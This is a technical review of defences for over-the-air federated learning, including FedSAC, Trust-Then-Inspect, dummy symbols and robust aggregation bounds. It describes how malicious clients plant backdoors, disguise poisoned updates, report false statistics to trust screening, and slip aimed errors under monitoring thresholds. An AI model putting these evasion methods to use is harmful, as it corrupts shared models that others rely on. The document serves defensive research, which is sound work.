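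To identify attackers, the server keeps a reputation for each client, which rises when the server accepts the client's group and falls when it discards the group. The size of each change depends on the client's weight and its estimated contribution to training. The server then treats the $M$ clients with the lowest reputations as malicious, so it has to know or guess the number of attackers, $M$.

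Honest clients also lose reputation when they share a group with an attacker. If the groups in this example were random and the server discarded every contaminated one, an honest client would lose reputation in 72% of rounds and a malicious one in every round. After ten rounds, one honest client on average would still have a record as bad as the attackers'. FedSAC spends its first ten rounds only collecting reputations and keeps updating them afterwards. It gives a suspected client zero weight, which freezes that client's reputation. An undetected attacker keeps losing reputation until its reputation falls below that of a wrongly suspected client, which can then return to training.

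The server next chooses the other clients' weights. It favours clients with long gradients and good channels, but a fairness term raises the weight of those that have contributed too little so far. Clients whose channels are too poor to transmit get zero weight, as suspects do. The server then ranks clients by channel strength divided by weight and groups neighbours in the ranking. A suspect's zero weight makes this ratio infinite, so all suspects end up at the same end of the ranking. Grouping similar ratios also reduces noise, because a client with a strong signal no longer has to match a much weaker one.

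Yao and colleagues tested the method on 40 clients, each of which held images from only one class. Their baseline grouped clients at random but used the same comparison with the server's own gradient.

| Dataset and attack | Accuracy gain over random groups | Fewer rounds to reach the same accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, reversed gradients | about 4.5% | 47.5% |
| CIFAR-10, reversed gradients | 6.2% | 60% |
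| CIFAR-10, random vectors | 7.1% | 67.5% |
| CIFAR-10, false labels | 5.9% | 54% |

On the digits, the gains were smaller against random vectors and false labels, which took the server longer to detect. The weights were essential on CIFAR-10, where grouping by channel alone gave little benefit and sometimes lowered accuracy. This happened because honest clients whose channels resembled an attacker's kept ending up in discarded groups.

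These results support adaptive grouping over random grouping. They don't show how FedSAC compares with the geometric median from Sifaou and Li's work, Weiszfeld's method or best-effort voting, because Yao and colleagues did not run those complete defences in these tests.

Yao and colleagues also compared different numbers of groups for the same total transmission time. FedSAC did best with two groups, while random assignment did best with five. With more groups, the server discarded fewer honest updates, but each round took longer, so fewer rounds fit in the available time. With two groups of 20, the server lost the updates of 14 honest clients when it discarded the group containing the six suspects, but the shorter rounds more than made up for this.

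Each client reports the length of its own gradient, so a malicious client could behave well at first and exaggerate that length to get a larger weight and gain reputation faster. The server also can't stop a suspected client with zero weight from transmitting, even in other groups' slots.

The proof that FedSAC eventually finds every attacker assumes that the server discards contaminated groups more often than clean ones. This may not hold if an attacker changes its update only slightly. Yao and colleagues argue that such a client no longer counts as malicious, but a backdoor can do serious harm without reducing the model's ordinary performance. The 2026 paper *Detecting and Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in OTA-FL Systems* addresses backdoors by moving part of the inspection to the clients.

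### The cost in airtime

All four defences lose some of the speed that justified analog transmission, because they need either extra slots in each round or extra rounds. The table uses the numbers from Sifaou and Li's first experiment, which had 100 clients, 9 of them malicious.

| Method | Uplink slots per round | What the defence relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Separate updates with a median | 100 | an honest majority |
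| Plain over-the-air average | 1 | no malicious clients |
| Weiszfeld's method | 1 per iteration | clients that weight their updates honestly |
| Best-effort voting | 1 | attackers with less total signal strength |
| Random groups | at least 19 | attackers that keep to their slots |
| Random groups, resampling with s = 2 | at least 37 | attackers that keep to their slots |
| FedSAC | at least 2 | clean data and a known number of attackers |

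Best-effort voting adds the least overhead here. If all clients have similar power and channels and the nine malicious ones reverse their gradients, 82% of the normal gradient remains, so training needs about 1.2 times as many rounds. Weiszfeld's method also needs a new broadcast for every iteration, so a client that must respond 30 times per round has to stay connected throughout. Smaller groups also reduce privacy, because a sum of two updates hides each client's update less well than a sum of 100.

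None of the four papers compares its defence with digital transmission that takes the same airtime. Sending updates separately takes 100 slots only if each client needs one radio symbol for each weight in the model, but digital clients can compress their updates. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels, a symbol can carry at most $\log_2(1+100)$, or about 6.7 bits. If each of 100 clients sends only the sign of each gradient entry, they need about 15 symbols per weight in total. Twenty over-the-air groups need 20 symbols per weight if each symbol carries one number. Real codes fall somewhat short of 6.7 bits, and sending only signs can reduce accuracy. But the server would receive each client's signs separately and could check who sent them, so no client could vote twice or more strongly than the rest.

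The server could also switch from over-the-air to separate transmission only when it needs the protection. Azimi-Abarghouyi and colleagues list this switching as an open problem, along with approximating a median or trimmed mean over the air. The server could, for example, use the plain sum in most rounds and add spot checks, in which it schedules a random client alone in a slot without telling the client that no one else will transmit. A malicious client then could not tell when it was being checked. With one check per round, the server would use two slots instead of one, and each of 100 clients would be checked about once every 100 rounds on average.

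## Detecting backdoors when only the sum is visible

A backdoor can leave a model's ordinary accuracy almost unchanged, so a server that monitors only accuracy will not detect it. In *Detecting and Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in OTA-FL Systems*, Ma, Lee and colleagues trained a network over the air to recognise 11 types of radio signal, with 6 of the 20 clients malicious. The model was 79.94% accurate, compared with 80.07% without an attack. But when an input carried the attackers' trigger, the model gave the label they wanted 99.97% of the time.

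Main-task accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model labels correctly. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that get the attacker's label. Malicious clients train on clean examples as well as triggered ones, so their updates still help with the main task. In one test on CIFAR-10, the attacked model was more accurate than the clean one (79.94% against 76.9%). Even if 1% of the test inputs carried the trigger, accuracy would fall by only about 0.7 points, which is less than the 2.3-point uncertainty in the attacked model's accuracy.

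*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) proves a similar limit for attacks on a single rare class. If the class makes up 1% of the test set, a model that misclassifies every example of it loses at most one percentage point of overall accuracy.

To measure the attack success rate directly, the server would need to know the trigger. Without it, the server has to look for signs of the backdoor in the clients' updates, but with over-the-air aggregation it receives only their sum.

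### Sorting clients before they transmit

Ma and colleagues propose a defence called Trust-Then-Inspect, which uses over-the-air aggregation only for clients that seem reliable. Each round works as follows:

1. Each client trains on its own data, calculates a few statistics about its update and reports them to the server.
2. The server combines each client's statistics into a trust score and ranks the clients. It labels the top 50% trusted, the next 30% suspicious and the bottom 20% malicious.
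3. The trusted clients transmit at the same time, and the server receives their sum.
4. Each suspicious client uploads its update separately. The server compares it with the trusted clients' average, one layer of the network at a time.
5. The server drops clients with a poor record and updates the model from the rest.

With 20 clients, ten transmit together, six upload separately and four are left out. That takes seven uplink slots, compared with one for a plain over-the-air sum and 20 for separate updates. Airtime again grows with the number of clients, and 100 clients split in the same proportions would need 31 slots.

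For images, the server uses three statistics. The first is the update's length relative to that of the model's weight vector, and the second is the angle between the two vectors. The third is spikiness, the share of the update's squared length that comes from its largest 1% of entries. If the entries followed a bell curve, this share would be about 8%, while a backdoor that changed only a few weights could bring it close to 100%. The radio and text tasks replace the angle with other indicators suited to their data.

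The server converts each statistic into a number $\phi$ between 0 and 1, where higher means more normal, and calculates the trust score of client $k$ as

$$\text{TS}_k=\sum_i \beta_i\,\phi_{k,i}.$$

The weights $\beta_i$ add up to 1. Ma and colleagues set them before deployment by simulating complete training runs under attack and searching for weights that gave high accuracy and a low attack success rate. A backdoor that differs from the simulated attacks might need different weights.

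### Comparing updates layer by layer

A malicious update can look normal as a whole but unusual in one layer, so the server checks each layer separately. It describes each suspicious update by features such as its length, its distance from the trusted average and how many of its entries are positive. It then splits the updates into two clusters and passes the one closer to the trusted average, provided its members' reputations are at least comparable. With non-IID data, malicious updates tend to resemble each other more than honest ones do, so the server does not simply choose the more uniform cluster.

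The server accepts an update that passes in at least 60% of the layers, so it can accept the backdoors that inspecting layers separately is meant to catch. Ma and colleagues write that backdoors often concentrate in the final layers, but in a five-layer network, an update that fails only in the last two still passes in 60%. The clustering also produces two groups every time, so in each layer, at least one of the six suspicious clients fails even if all six are honest.

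A client's reputation rises by one point each time its update enters the final average. After a warm-up period, the server removes any client whose reputation is below

$$\text{median}-\text{MAD},$$

where MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the clients' reputations from the median. In the published algorithm, the server applies this filter after the trusted clients have transmitted. But it can't take one client's update out of a sum it has already received, so a real system would have to apply the filter before transmission.

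### Results against four backdoor attacks

The tests used radio signals from RML2016.10A, news articles in four categories from AG News, and images from CIFAR-10. The six malicious clients attacked throughout the 100 rounds, and each client had a different random mix of classes. Ma and colleagues tested four attacks:

- Bounded scaling enlarges the malicious update but keeps its length within a normal-looking range.
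- The Euclidean-constrained attack keeps the update within a set distance of a normal-looking one.
- The cosine-constrained attack keeps its direction close to that of honest updates and limits its length.
- Neurotoxin changes weights that honest clients rarely update, so their training is less likely to erase the backdoor.

The table gives attack success rates without and with the defence.

| Attack | Radio signals | News | CIFAR-10, small network | CIFAR-10, ResNet9 |
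|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded scaling | 100% → 13% | 100% → 22% | 96% → 11% | 98% → 11% |
| Euclidean-constrained | 84% → 11% | 100% → 24% | 89% → 10% | 82% → 10% |
| Cosine-constrained | 70% → 10% | 100% → 18% | 83% → 9% | 70% → 10% |
| Neurotoxin | 100% → 12% | 68% → 22% | 77% → 11% | 78% → 11% |

Ma and colleagues compare how often the defended models give the attacker's label with random guessing, which would give it 9% of the time for radio signals, 25% for news and 10% for CIFAR-10. This comparison is fair if some of the triggered inputs already belong to the attacker's chosen class. If none do, a clean model would give that label much less often, perhaps 4% of the time for news and 3% for CIFAR-10, and the defended models' rates would suggest that a weak backdoor survived. The rates are close to random guessing on all three datasets, which suggests that the tests did include such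 inputs and that the defence worked. Testing a clean model on the same triggered inputs would show whether a backdoor remained.

The defence had a modest effect on main-task accuracy.

| | Radio signals | News | CIFAR-10, small network | CIFAR-10, ResNet9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 80.1% | 90.4% | 76.9% | 82.8% |
| Bounded scaling, defended | 78.2% | 86.9% | 77.9% | 81.4% |
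| Euclidean-constrained, defended | 77.6% | 85.5% | 76.9% | 79.1% |
| Cosine-constrained, defended | 77.6% | 87.9% | 75.7% | 78.7% |
| Neurotoxin, defended | 79.1% | 88.1% | 76.9% | 79.4% |

The largest loss was 4.9 points, on news. In further tests on CIFAR-10, attack success rose noticeably only when an overwhelming number of clients were malicious. Inspecting 40% of clients and trusting only 30% generally lowered attack success further. The paper specifies no channel noise or fading, so these results are evidence of how well the server sorts clients, but not of how the defence works over a poor radio link.

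### Which parts of the defence matter

Ma and colleagues also removed parts of the defence and compared it with other methods. The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10 with the small network.

| Method | Bounded scaling | Euclidean | Cosine | Neurotoxin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full defence | 11% | 10% | 9% | 11% |
| Trust score from angle only | 11% | 11% | 63% | 16% |
| Trust score from length only | 90% | 77% | 46% | 11% |
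| Trust score from spikiness only | 11% | 10% | 11% | 54% |
| Inspection of whole updates, not layers | 12% | 10% | 12% | 62% |
| Best-effort voting | 90% | 54% | 45% | 32% |
| FedSAC | 97% | 87% | 80% | 77% |

Each statistic failed on its own against at least one attack. Spikiness alone matched the full score against three of the four attacks and failed only against Neurotoxin, which length stopped on its own. Inspecting layers separately also helped only against Neurotoxin, cutting attack success from 62% to 11%.

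Fan and colleagues designed best-effort voting so that honest clients transmit at full power. The version tested here instead gives trusted clients a weight of 1, suspicious ones 0.1 and the rest 0, so the comparison is little evidence of how well their design works. FedSAC, which sorted the clients into five groups and kept the three whose averages best matched a clean reference, did no better than having no defence. Ma and colleagues point out that a carefully disguised update is hard to isolate once it is mixed with honest ones in a group.

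Trust-Then-Inspect took 20.9 seconds per round, compared with 18.5 for best-effort voting and 17.1 for FedSAC. None of the four attacks adjusts its trigger during training to suit the model. In the digital tests of *BackFed* (2025), no robust aggregation rule reliably stopped backdoors that adjust their triggers this way.

### When clients report false statistics

The server never sees a trusted client's update, so it has to accept that client's statistics without checking them. Ma and colleagues assume that the statistics come from the client's true update and reach the server through "a trusted or authenticated reporting interface". Under this assumption, an attacker can design its update to score well but can't report the statistics of a different update. They therefore describe the trust score as rough screening, not a security guarantee.

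Authentication alone does not justify this assumption, because it proves who sent a report but not that the report is true. A malicious client could compute an honest update, report its statistics and then transmit a poisoned update instead.

If all six malicious clients did this well enough to rank in the trusted top ten, the defence would double their share of the over-the-air sum from 30% to 60%. Even if the server then accepted all six suspicious clients, who would be honest, the attackers would still make up 6 of the 16 clients in the final average. The server might well reject some of those honest clients, because it would compare them with a poisoned average.

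The test with length as the only statistic gives an idea of the damage. Bounded scaling succeeded 90% of the time even with the layer inspection and the reputation system in place, compared with 96% without any defence. The later stages evidently can't make up for a trust score that favours the attackers. False reports would also earn malicious clients a reputation point in every round. Ma and colleagues suggest that the server could eventually rely on reputation alone, which would make the attackers' advantage permanent.

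For the image task, the server could check the reports without using extra airtime. Multiplying an update's relative length by the cosine of its angle gives its component along the model's weight vector. These components add up just as the updates do, so their total should match the same component of the received sum. However, a malicious client could adjust its poisoned update to have the component it reported. Matching that component is only one condition on an update with thousands of entries, so the check would catch only clients that report false values carelessly.

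The spot checks suggested in the previous section would be harder to evade because the server would calculate the checked client's statistics itself. If the server checked one of the ten trusted clients each round, a client that lied every time would have about a 12% chance of escaping detection for 20 rounds.

### What secure hardware or a proof would have to supply

Some processors have a protected area that the device's other software can't alter. Sentinel, the system in *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), uses this area to record which steps a client's training program runs and how it uses the data, weights and gradients. At the end of the round, the protected area signs the record together with the update and a fresh random number from the server. The random number prevents the client from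 reusing an old report. A prototype on Raspberry Pi computers added little to running time or memory use.

The Sentinel server receives each update with its signed record, so it can check that the two belong together. In over-the-air aggregation, the server receives only the sum, so the protected area would have to calculate the statistics itself and control what the radio transmits. Otherwise the client could swap the update after the hardware signed the record.

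Sentinel is meant for devices that an attacker takes over through software flaws, and Zhang and colleagues do not claim a full defence against physical attacks. An attacker with physical access to the device could put a second transmitter next to it, whose signal would enter the sum like any jammer's. A correct record of training also can't show that the labels were true when the client collected its data.

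Cryptography offers another approach. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. In *Zero-Knowledge Federated Learning* (2025), clients prove how well their models perform, and the server later checks a digital fingerprint of each uploaded model to confirm it is the one in the proof. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026), clients publish commitments, which are sealed records they can't change later, and outsiders use these to verify that the server compared and filtered the updates correctly.

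An over-the-air server receives no individual uploads that it could check against a fingerprint or commitment. Some commitments can be added together, so in principle the server could check the sum it receives against the sum of the clients' commitments. But this check works only if the two match exactly, and radio noise makes the received sum inexact. The noise would have to be removed completely, for example by having clients send whole numbers over a channel clear enough for the server to round each sum correctly.

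Computing the proofs also takes time. In *ZKP-FedEval* (2025), a client needed about 0.4 to 0.5 seconds to evaluate a small digit-recognition network and prove that its loss was below a limit. Proving that a client had trained correctly would take far more computation.

### Honest clients with unusual data

Even with truthful reports, there is a second problem: the server excludes the bottom 20% of clients in every round, even when none are malicious. If all 20 clients are honest, it still excludes four. These are likely to be clients with unusual data, and the same ones may rank last every time.

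Su and colleagues' argument about blocked updates implies that leaving out 20% of clients can shift the average gradient by up to 45% of $G$, which measures how much the clients' data differ. A jammer would have to block four uplinks in every round to have the same effect. This shift is not visible in Ma and colleagues' main results because every defended run behind those results included six malicious clients.

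*Cross-Attack Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) calls this kind of standing loss a "robustness tax" and criticises Krum for also discarding a fixed number of clients. It proposes a rule that leaves updates unchanged within a dead zone. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) warns that systems may undervalue or exclude clients with rare data, although a model may need those data to work well for everyone.

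The reputation filter can make the exclusion permanent. Suppose that after 20 rounds, 12 of the 20 clients have taken part every time. The median reputation is then 20 and the median absolute deviation is zero, so the server removes every client with fewer than 20 points, including an honest client that missed a single round. A removed client earns no more points, while the others keep gaining them. The filter allows larger gaps in reputation when participation varies more, but a removed client still cannot return.

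Ma and colleagues also describe a version with fixed score thresholds, which might not exclude any clients. They used fixed shares in their tests because trust scores can change from round to round. Another option would be to inspect the bottom 20% as well. With 20 clients, this would take 11 slots instead of seven, but the server would reject clients only after inspecting their updates. The reputation filter would also need a way for clients to recover their reputation.

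### Dummy symbols for detecting outside interference

This screening does not protect the trusted clients' sum from a jammer. *Detecting Active Attacks in Over-the-Air Computation using Dummy Samples* (Nordlund, Chen and Larsson, 2023) developed the dummy samples mentioned earlier, which are extra numbers whose correct sum the server knows.

In the better design, all the dummies are zero. If the clients sent plain zeros, an attacker could notice the silence and stop transmitting during it. Each client therefore joins its data and dummies into one vector and multiplies it by a secret matrix, which mixes the numbers without changing the vector's length. The server reverses the mixing after it receives the sum.

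For example, a 45-degree rotation turns a data value of 3 and a dummy value of 0 into the pair (2.12, 2.12). If a jammer adds 4 to the first number, the server receives (6.12, 2.12) and rotates it back to (5.83, −2.83). The dummy should be 0, so the −2.83 reveals the interference.

Wherever the jammer puts its energy, a random matrix spreads it evenly, on average, across the $L$ data values and $D$ dummies, so the dummies receive an average share of $D/(L+D)$. The server adds up the dummies' squared magnitudes and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold.

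Nordlund and colleagues simulated 100 clients that each sent 1,000 data values and one attacker with the same power limit as a client. Five dummies with the secret matrix worked about as well as 100 random dummies without it. Their model implies that, with a steady channel and a 1% false alarm rate, a server using five dummies would detect 90% of attacks that have about four times the power of the noise. With 100 dummies, it would detect the same share of attacks at about 0.4 times the noise power.

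This method can reveal a jammer or a strong accidental burst, but it can't tell the two apart or recover the correct sum. The server can discard the round and try again, but a jammer that never stops can still halt training. If the clients change the matrix in every round, the mixing turns a steady push into random noise, much as secret random signs do. Nordlund and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know about the scheme, but knowing about it shouldn't help an outsider much as long as the matrix stays secret.

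Non-zero dummies could reveal a missing client. If each of 20 clients is supposed to send a 1 and the server receives a sum of 18, two updates are probably missing. Zero-valued dummies can't reveal this, because the correct sum is zero however many clients transmit.

A malicious client is harder to expose because it needs the secret matrix to take part, so it can send correct dummies and poison only the data. All four backdoor attacks above would pass the test this way. An honest client whose training data a jammer had corrupted would also pass. Nordlund and colleagues limit their claims to attackers outside the system.

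*Detecting Model Poisoning Attacks Via Dummy Symbol Insertion* (Zhou, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to federated learning. According to Ma and colleagues, clients insert a set number of dummy symbols into their gradients so that the server can detect attackers. A client that poisons only its data does not change these symbols. It does change them if, for instance, it increases the power of its whole transmission and the dummies are not zero. Even then, a wrong sum would not identify the client responsible.

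## Why a protected channel does not guarantee a sound model

If every update reached the server without error, a malicious client's update would reach it without error too. Suppose the server takes the plain average of $n$ updates, $f$ of them malicious. Let $\bar g_H$ be the average of the honest updates, $\bar g_M$ the average of the malicious ones and $e$ the error that the radio channel adds. The server gets

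$$\hat g=\bar g_H+\frac{f}{n}\left(\bar g_M-\bar g_H\right)+e.$$

Beamforming and spreading reduce $e$ but do not affect the middle term, whose size and direction the attacker chooses. If 4 of 20 clients are malicious, the attacker can shift the average by any amount by having each of them send an update that is off by five times that amount.

A robust aggregation rule limits the middle term only while enough honest updates reach the server. A jammer can block honest updates until half of those the server receives come from malicious clients. Protection against jamming also relies on a condition that malicious clients can remove.

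Robust aggregation rules also give some protection against a bad channel. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) lists degraded network connections among the causes of corrupted updates, along with faulty hardware and compromised data. If updates arrive separately, a median can tolerate one garbled in transit just as it tolerates a malicious one, but each garbled update counts toward the minority of bad updates it can handle. An antenna array does not protect against poisoned updates, because their radio signals look the same as those of sound updates.

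The table compares the main cases.

| Case | Attacker | What the defender must know | What the tests measured | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and Sagduyu, jamming chosen clients | Outside jammer | No defence tested | Accuracy | Simulation |
| Shuvo and colleagues, jamming a 5G network | Outside jammer | No special defence tested | Round time, accuracy | Radio hardware |
| Su and colleagues, fixed averaging weights | Jammer that picks whom to silence | How many clients it invited | Accuracy | Theory, simulation |
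| Severi and colleagues, clipping and up-sampling | Jammer with malicious clients | The class to protect, with examples of it | Accuracy on that class | Simulation |
| Barkatsa and colleagues, aggregation with power control | Malicious clients that also jam | Probabilities of who is malicious | Accuracy, time, energy | Theory, simulation |
| R-SFLLM, beamforming | Outside jammer | Jamming directions, clients' channels | Squared error (set by the SINR), accuracy | Theory, simulation |
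| Reflecting panel | Outside interferers | Clients' paths via the panel, interference statistics | Accuracy | Theory, simulation |
| Spectrum Breathing | Outside interference | Interference power, a secret sequence | Accuracy | Theory, simulation |
| Median Anchored Clipping | Random bursts | A suitable clipping limit | Accuracy | Theory, simulation |
| Dummy samples | Outside transmitter | A secret matrix, the noise level | Share of attacks detected | Theory, simulation |
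| Best-effort voting | Malicious clients | Clients' gradient statistics | Accuracy | Theory, simulation |
| Sifaou and Li, random groups | Malicious clients | An upper limit on their number | Accuracy | Theory, simulation |
| Yao and colleagues, FedSAC | Malicious clients | Their number, some clean data | Accuracy | Theory, simulation |
| Trust-Then-Inspect | Malicious clients planting a backdoor | Truthful statistics from clients | Accuracy, backdoor success | Simulation |

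No test of the beamforming, panel, spreading or clipping methods included a malicious client. Only one row gives backdoor success, and a backdoor barely changes accuracy. The only row with radio hardware covers ordinary digital links with no special defence.

### Two errors of the same size

Most of the channel defences aim for a small mean squared error. Azimi-Abarghouyi and colleagues warn against judging over-the-air training by that figure alone. Their simulations show that, even without an attacker, the same radio conditions can be good enough for one model and not for another. Thirty clients trained under those conditions on two tasks. On handwritten digits, with a small network, every method learned something useful. On CIFAR-10, with a larger network, two of the methods had much higher and more erratic losses, though they ran this test only once.

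An attacker makes the problem worse, because squared error measures the length of an error but not its direction. For example, suppose a linear classifier with 10,000 weights adds up the weights of the features present in an input and answers "safe" if the sum is positive. An ordinary input has 400 features, and the attacker's trigger is 100 other features that never appear in ordinary inputs. An error in the weights from random noise and one from a malicious client can then have the same squared error but different effects on the classifier's answers.

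| | Random error | Aimed error |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the weights | about 0.01 in all 10,000 | 0.1 in the 100 trigger weights |
| Squared error | 1 | 1 |
| Change in an ordinary input's score | about 0.2 either way | 0 |
| Change in a triggered input's score | about 0.2 either way | +10 |

If the correct model gives dangerous inputs a score of −3, the random error almost never changes an answer, but the aimed error raises that score to +7 whenever the trigger is present. The aimed error has no effect on a test set without triggers.

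A small enough error bound would still rule out the attack. An error of length $r$ can change the trigger's contribution by at most $10r$, so the answer is safe if the squared error stays below 0.09. If the error were random noise, this model could tolerate a squared error of about 20. A radio engineer who sets the limit by testing with noise would therefore allow a squared error over 200 times too large. The bound on the training loss in R-SFLLM has a similar weakness, since it limits the average change, not the change on inputs that an attacker picks.

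The attacker can also build the same backdoor slowly, by adding 0.001 to each trigger weight in each of 100 rounds. The squared error is then only 0.0001 per round.

A coordinate-wise median would stop this attack. The trigger features never appear in honest clients' data, so honest clients send zeros for those weights, and the median is zero as long as these clients are the majority. The attacker does better by targeting weights for which honest clients send different values.

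### The error floor from non-IID data

Disagreement among honest clients sets a limit on what any robust rule can achieve, even on perfect links. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, measured this disagreement with two numbers, $G$ and $B$. If $\nabla L_i$ is the gradient of honest client $i$ and $\nabla L_H$ the average over all honest clients, they require

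$$\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\ \text{honest}}\lVert\nabla L_i-\nabla L_H\rVert^2\ \le\ G^2+B^2\,\lVert\nabla L_H\rVert^2.$$

$G$ covers the disagreement that remains at the best shared model, where the average gradient is zero. $B$ describes how quickly the disagreement grows as the model moves away from that point. Earlier theory mostly assumed $B=0$, which fails even when the task is fitting a straight line. In one of Allouah and colleagues' examples, two clients have the gradients $\theta$ and 0, where $\theta$ is the model's only weight. The left-hand side is then $\theta^2/4$, which no fixed $G$ can bound for every $\theta$, but $B=1$ fits exactly.

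They proved that the final model's loss must exceed the lowest possible loss, in the worst case, by at least

$$\varepsilon\ \ge\ \frac{G^2}{8\mu}\times\frac{f}{n-2f-B^2f},$$

where $\mu$ describes how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum. More rounds of training don't lower this floor. The guarantee vanishes altogether once the malicious share reaches $1/(2+B^2)$, which is below one half whenever $B$ is above zero. For 20 clients, this gives:

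| $B^2$ | Breakdown point | Most malicious clients tolerated | Second factor with 4 malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 9 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 6 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1/5 | 3 | no finite limit |

The proof rests on two situations that the server can't tell apart. In both, four clients pull a weight towards 10 and four others pull it towards 0, each with strength 1. The remaining twelve, a majority, are honest in both situations and also pull towards 0, but their data contain little information about this weight, so each pulls with a strength of only 1/12. If the four clients pulling towards 10 are malicious, the correct weight is 0. If the four strong clients pulling towards 0 are malicious, the correct weight is 8, because the honest pull towards 10 is four times the total pull of the twelve. The server receives the same updates in both cases, so any weight it chooses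 is wrong by at least 4 in one of them.

Jamming makes this worse. With $B^2=1$ and 4 malicious clients out of 20, the attacker can remove the guarantee by blocking 8 honest updates, compared with 12 if $B$ were zero.

The proof uses simple bowl-shaped losses, so the floor also applies to methods meant for all smooth losses, but it is a worst case. Allouah and colleagues also trained a linear model with seven honest clients, each holding a single data point, and three malicious ones. A trimmed mean did well against four known attacks when the server first averaged each update with its nearest neighbours. In the more recent *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025), the server learns how much weight to give each client while it trains the model. The proof for that method also guarantees only that training under attack ends near the optimum.

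### Attacks that fit the rule

A robust aggregation rule limits how far its result can be from the honest average, but *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains that this doesn't guarantee that the result points the right way. In inner product manipulation, malicious clients exploit this by estimating the average honest gradient and sending a small multiple of it with the sign reversed.

Suppose five honest clients send updates of −4, −1, 1, 3 and 6 for one weight, which average 1, and two malicious clients both send −1. The malicious values are well inside the honest range, but the median of all seven is −1, so a server that uses the median moves the weight in the wrong direction. The plain mean is 0.43, which has the right sign, so the robust rule does worse here than no defence.

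"A Little Is Enough", an attack from 2019, calculates how far malicious clients can shift a value and still form a majority together with the honest clients whose values lie even further out. If honest values follow a bell curve, 4 malicious clients out of 20 can shift each weight by about 0.16 standard deviations. This small shift can still do damage because it applies to every weight in every round and is often larger than the weight's true gradient. The malicious update is also closer to the honest average than nearly any honest update is, so a rule that looks for outliers is unlikely to drop it. If a jammer blocks eight honest updates, the permitted shift doubles to 0.32 standard deviations.

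Other attacks search for the most harmful update that the aggregation rule will still accept. The version of the Fang attack that targets Krum shrinks a harmful change step by step until Krum would select the resulting update. Min-Max keeps the malicious update's distance from every honest update within the largest distance between any two honest updates. Non-IID data push honest updates farther apart, which loosens this limit.

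A 2023 comparison covered Krum, the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean and Bulyan. Bulyan uses Krum to select a set of updates and then, for each weight, averages the values nearest the median. On CIFAR-10, the most damaging attack differed between rules. Min-Sum, an attack related to Min-Max that limits the sum of squared distances, cut accuracy by 37.6 points under Krum but by only 0.8 under the median. Without any attack, Krum was already about 15 points less accurate than the trimmed mean.

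Zhang and colleagues have since run a much larger benchmark, with 15 attacks, 17 defences and 2,040 settings. The table gives average results on handwritten digits when clients sent a gradient after every training step. The accuracy columns cover eight attacks meant to ruin the model, and the success columns cover seven meant to produce particular wrong answers, mostly through backdoors.

| Rule | Accuracy, IID | Accuracy, non-IID | Attack success, IID | Attack success, non-IID |
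|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 71.2% | 47.0% | 77.7% | 62.5% |
| Krum | 70.4% | 45.5% | 11.7% | 39.0% |
| Bulyan | 69.8% | 44.6% | 10.6% | 22.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 72.6% | 39.8% | 74.7% | 58.4% |
| Median | 91.9% | 52.3% | 21.1% | 39.3% |
| FLTrust | 95.4% | 88.3% | 20.1% | 20.4% |

On non-IID data, Krum, Bulyan and the trimmed mean were all less accurate than the plain mean. But Krum and Bulyan were far better against the targeted attacks, so accuracy alone is a poor basis for choosing an aggregation rule. The effect of the Min-Max attack depended heavily on the data. Averaged over the defences, accuracy under this attack was 87.2% on IID digits and 27.6% on non-IID digits.

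Zhang and colleagues conclude that there are almost no robust defences for non-IID data. Their digit results support this, but the conclusion is too pessimistic for one of their CIFAR-10 settings. When clients took several local steps per round, Bulyan and the median averaged about 71% accuracy on non-IID data, compared with 57% for the mean. Sophisticated attacks also weren't always the strongest. "A Little Is Enough" lowered accuracy by only about one point on CIFAR-10, where its formula gave too small a shift, while random noise lowered it by 21 points.

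FLTrust did best overall because the server had clean data from the same distribution as the clients'. *GuardFed* (2025) describes a growing family of defences that test updates on such data, and finds them more resilient than purely statistical rules. But if the server's data has no examples of a rare class, updates from an honest client that has them will look wrong.

Attackers can also adapt during training. *Stealth by Conformity* (2025) introduced CHAMP, an attack that uses indirect feedback from the aggregation process to rebalance doing harm and looking normal. Against nine robust defences on two datasets, it raised attack success by an average of 47%. A client that receives every new shared model is well placed to look for such feedback, so a reliable downlink helps this attacker too.

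### Defences that work against each other

It would be natural to install a channel defence and a robust rule side by side. Some combinations make matters worse.

Scheduling shows most clearly how reducing channel error can make the aggregate less accurate. In over-the-air aggregation, the weakest channel limits accuracy for all clients, so many designs leave weak clients out. *Over-The-Air Federated Learning: Status Quo, Open Challenges, and Future Directions* (Xiao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) explains that including more clients per round speeds up training, but those with poor channels add error. The usual error figure leaves out the bias that excluding clients introduces. Suppose 18 clients send 2 and two clients with half the channel strength send 12, so the full average is 3. Suppose also that noise causes a squared error of 0.40 when all 20 take part. Excluding the two weak clients reduces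 this error to 0.12, but the result now centres on 2 instead of 3, so its squared error against the full average is 1.12.

If channels change from round to round, the excluded clients take part in later rounds, but a sensor behind a thick wall may never take part. Azimi-Abarghouyi and colleagues list protecting clients with important data and poor channels as an open problem.

Scheduling can also help an attacker directly. Four malicious clients out of 20 could have the best channels because they sit close to the server. If the server admits the eight clients with the best channels, half of them are malicious and a median loses its guarantee. If it chose eight clients at random, that would happen in only 1.4% of rounds. Choosing clients first and then giving those with weak channels more airtime avoids the problem but makes rounds slower.

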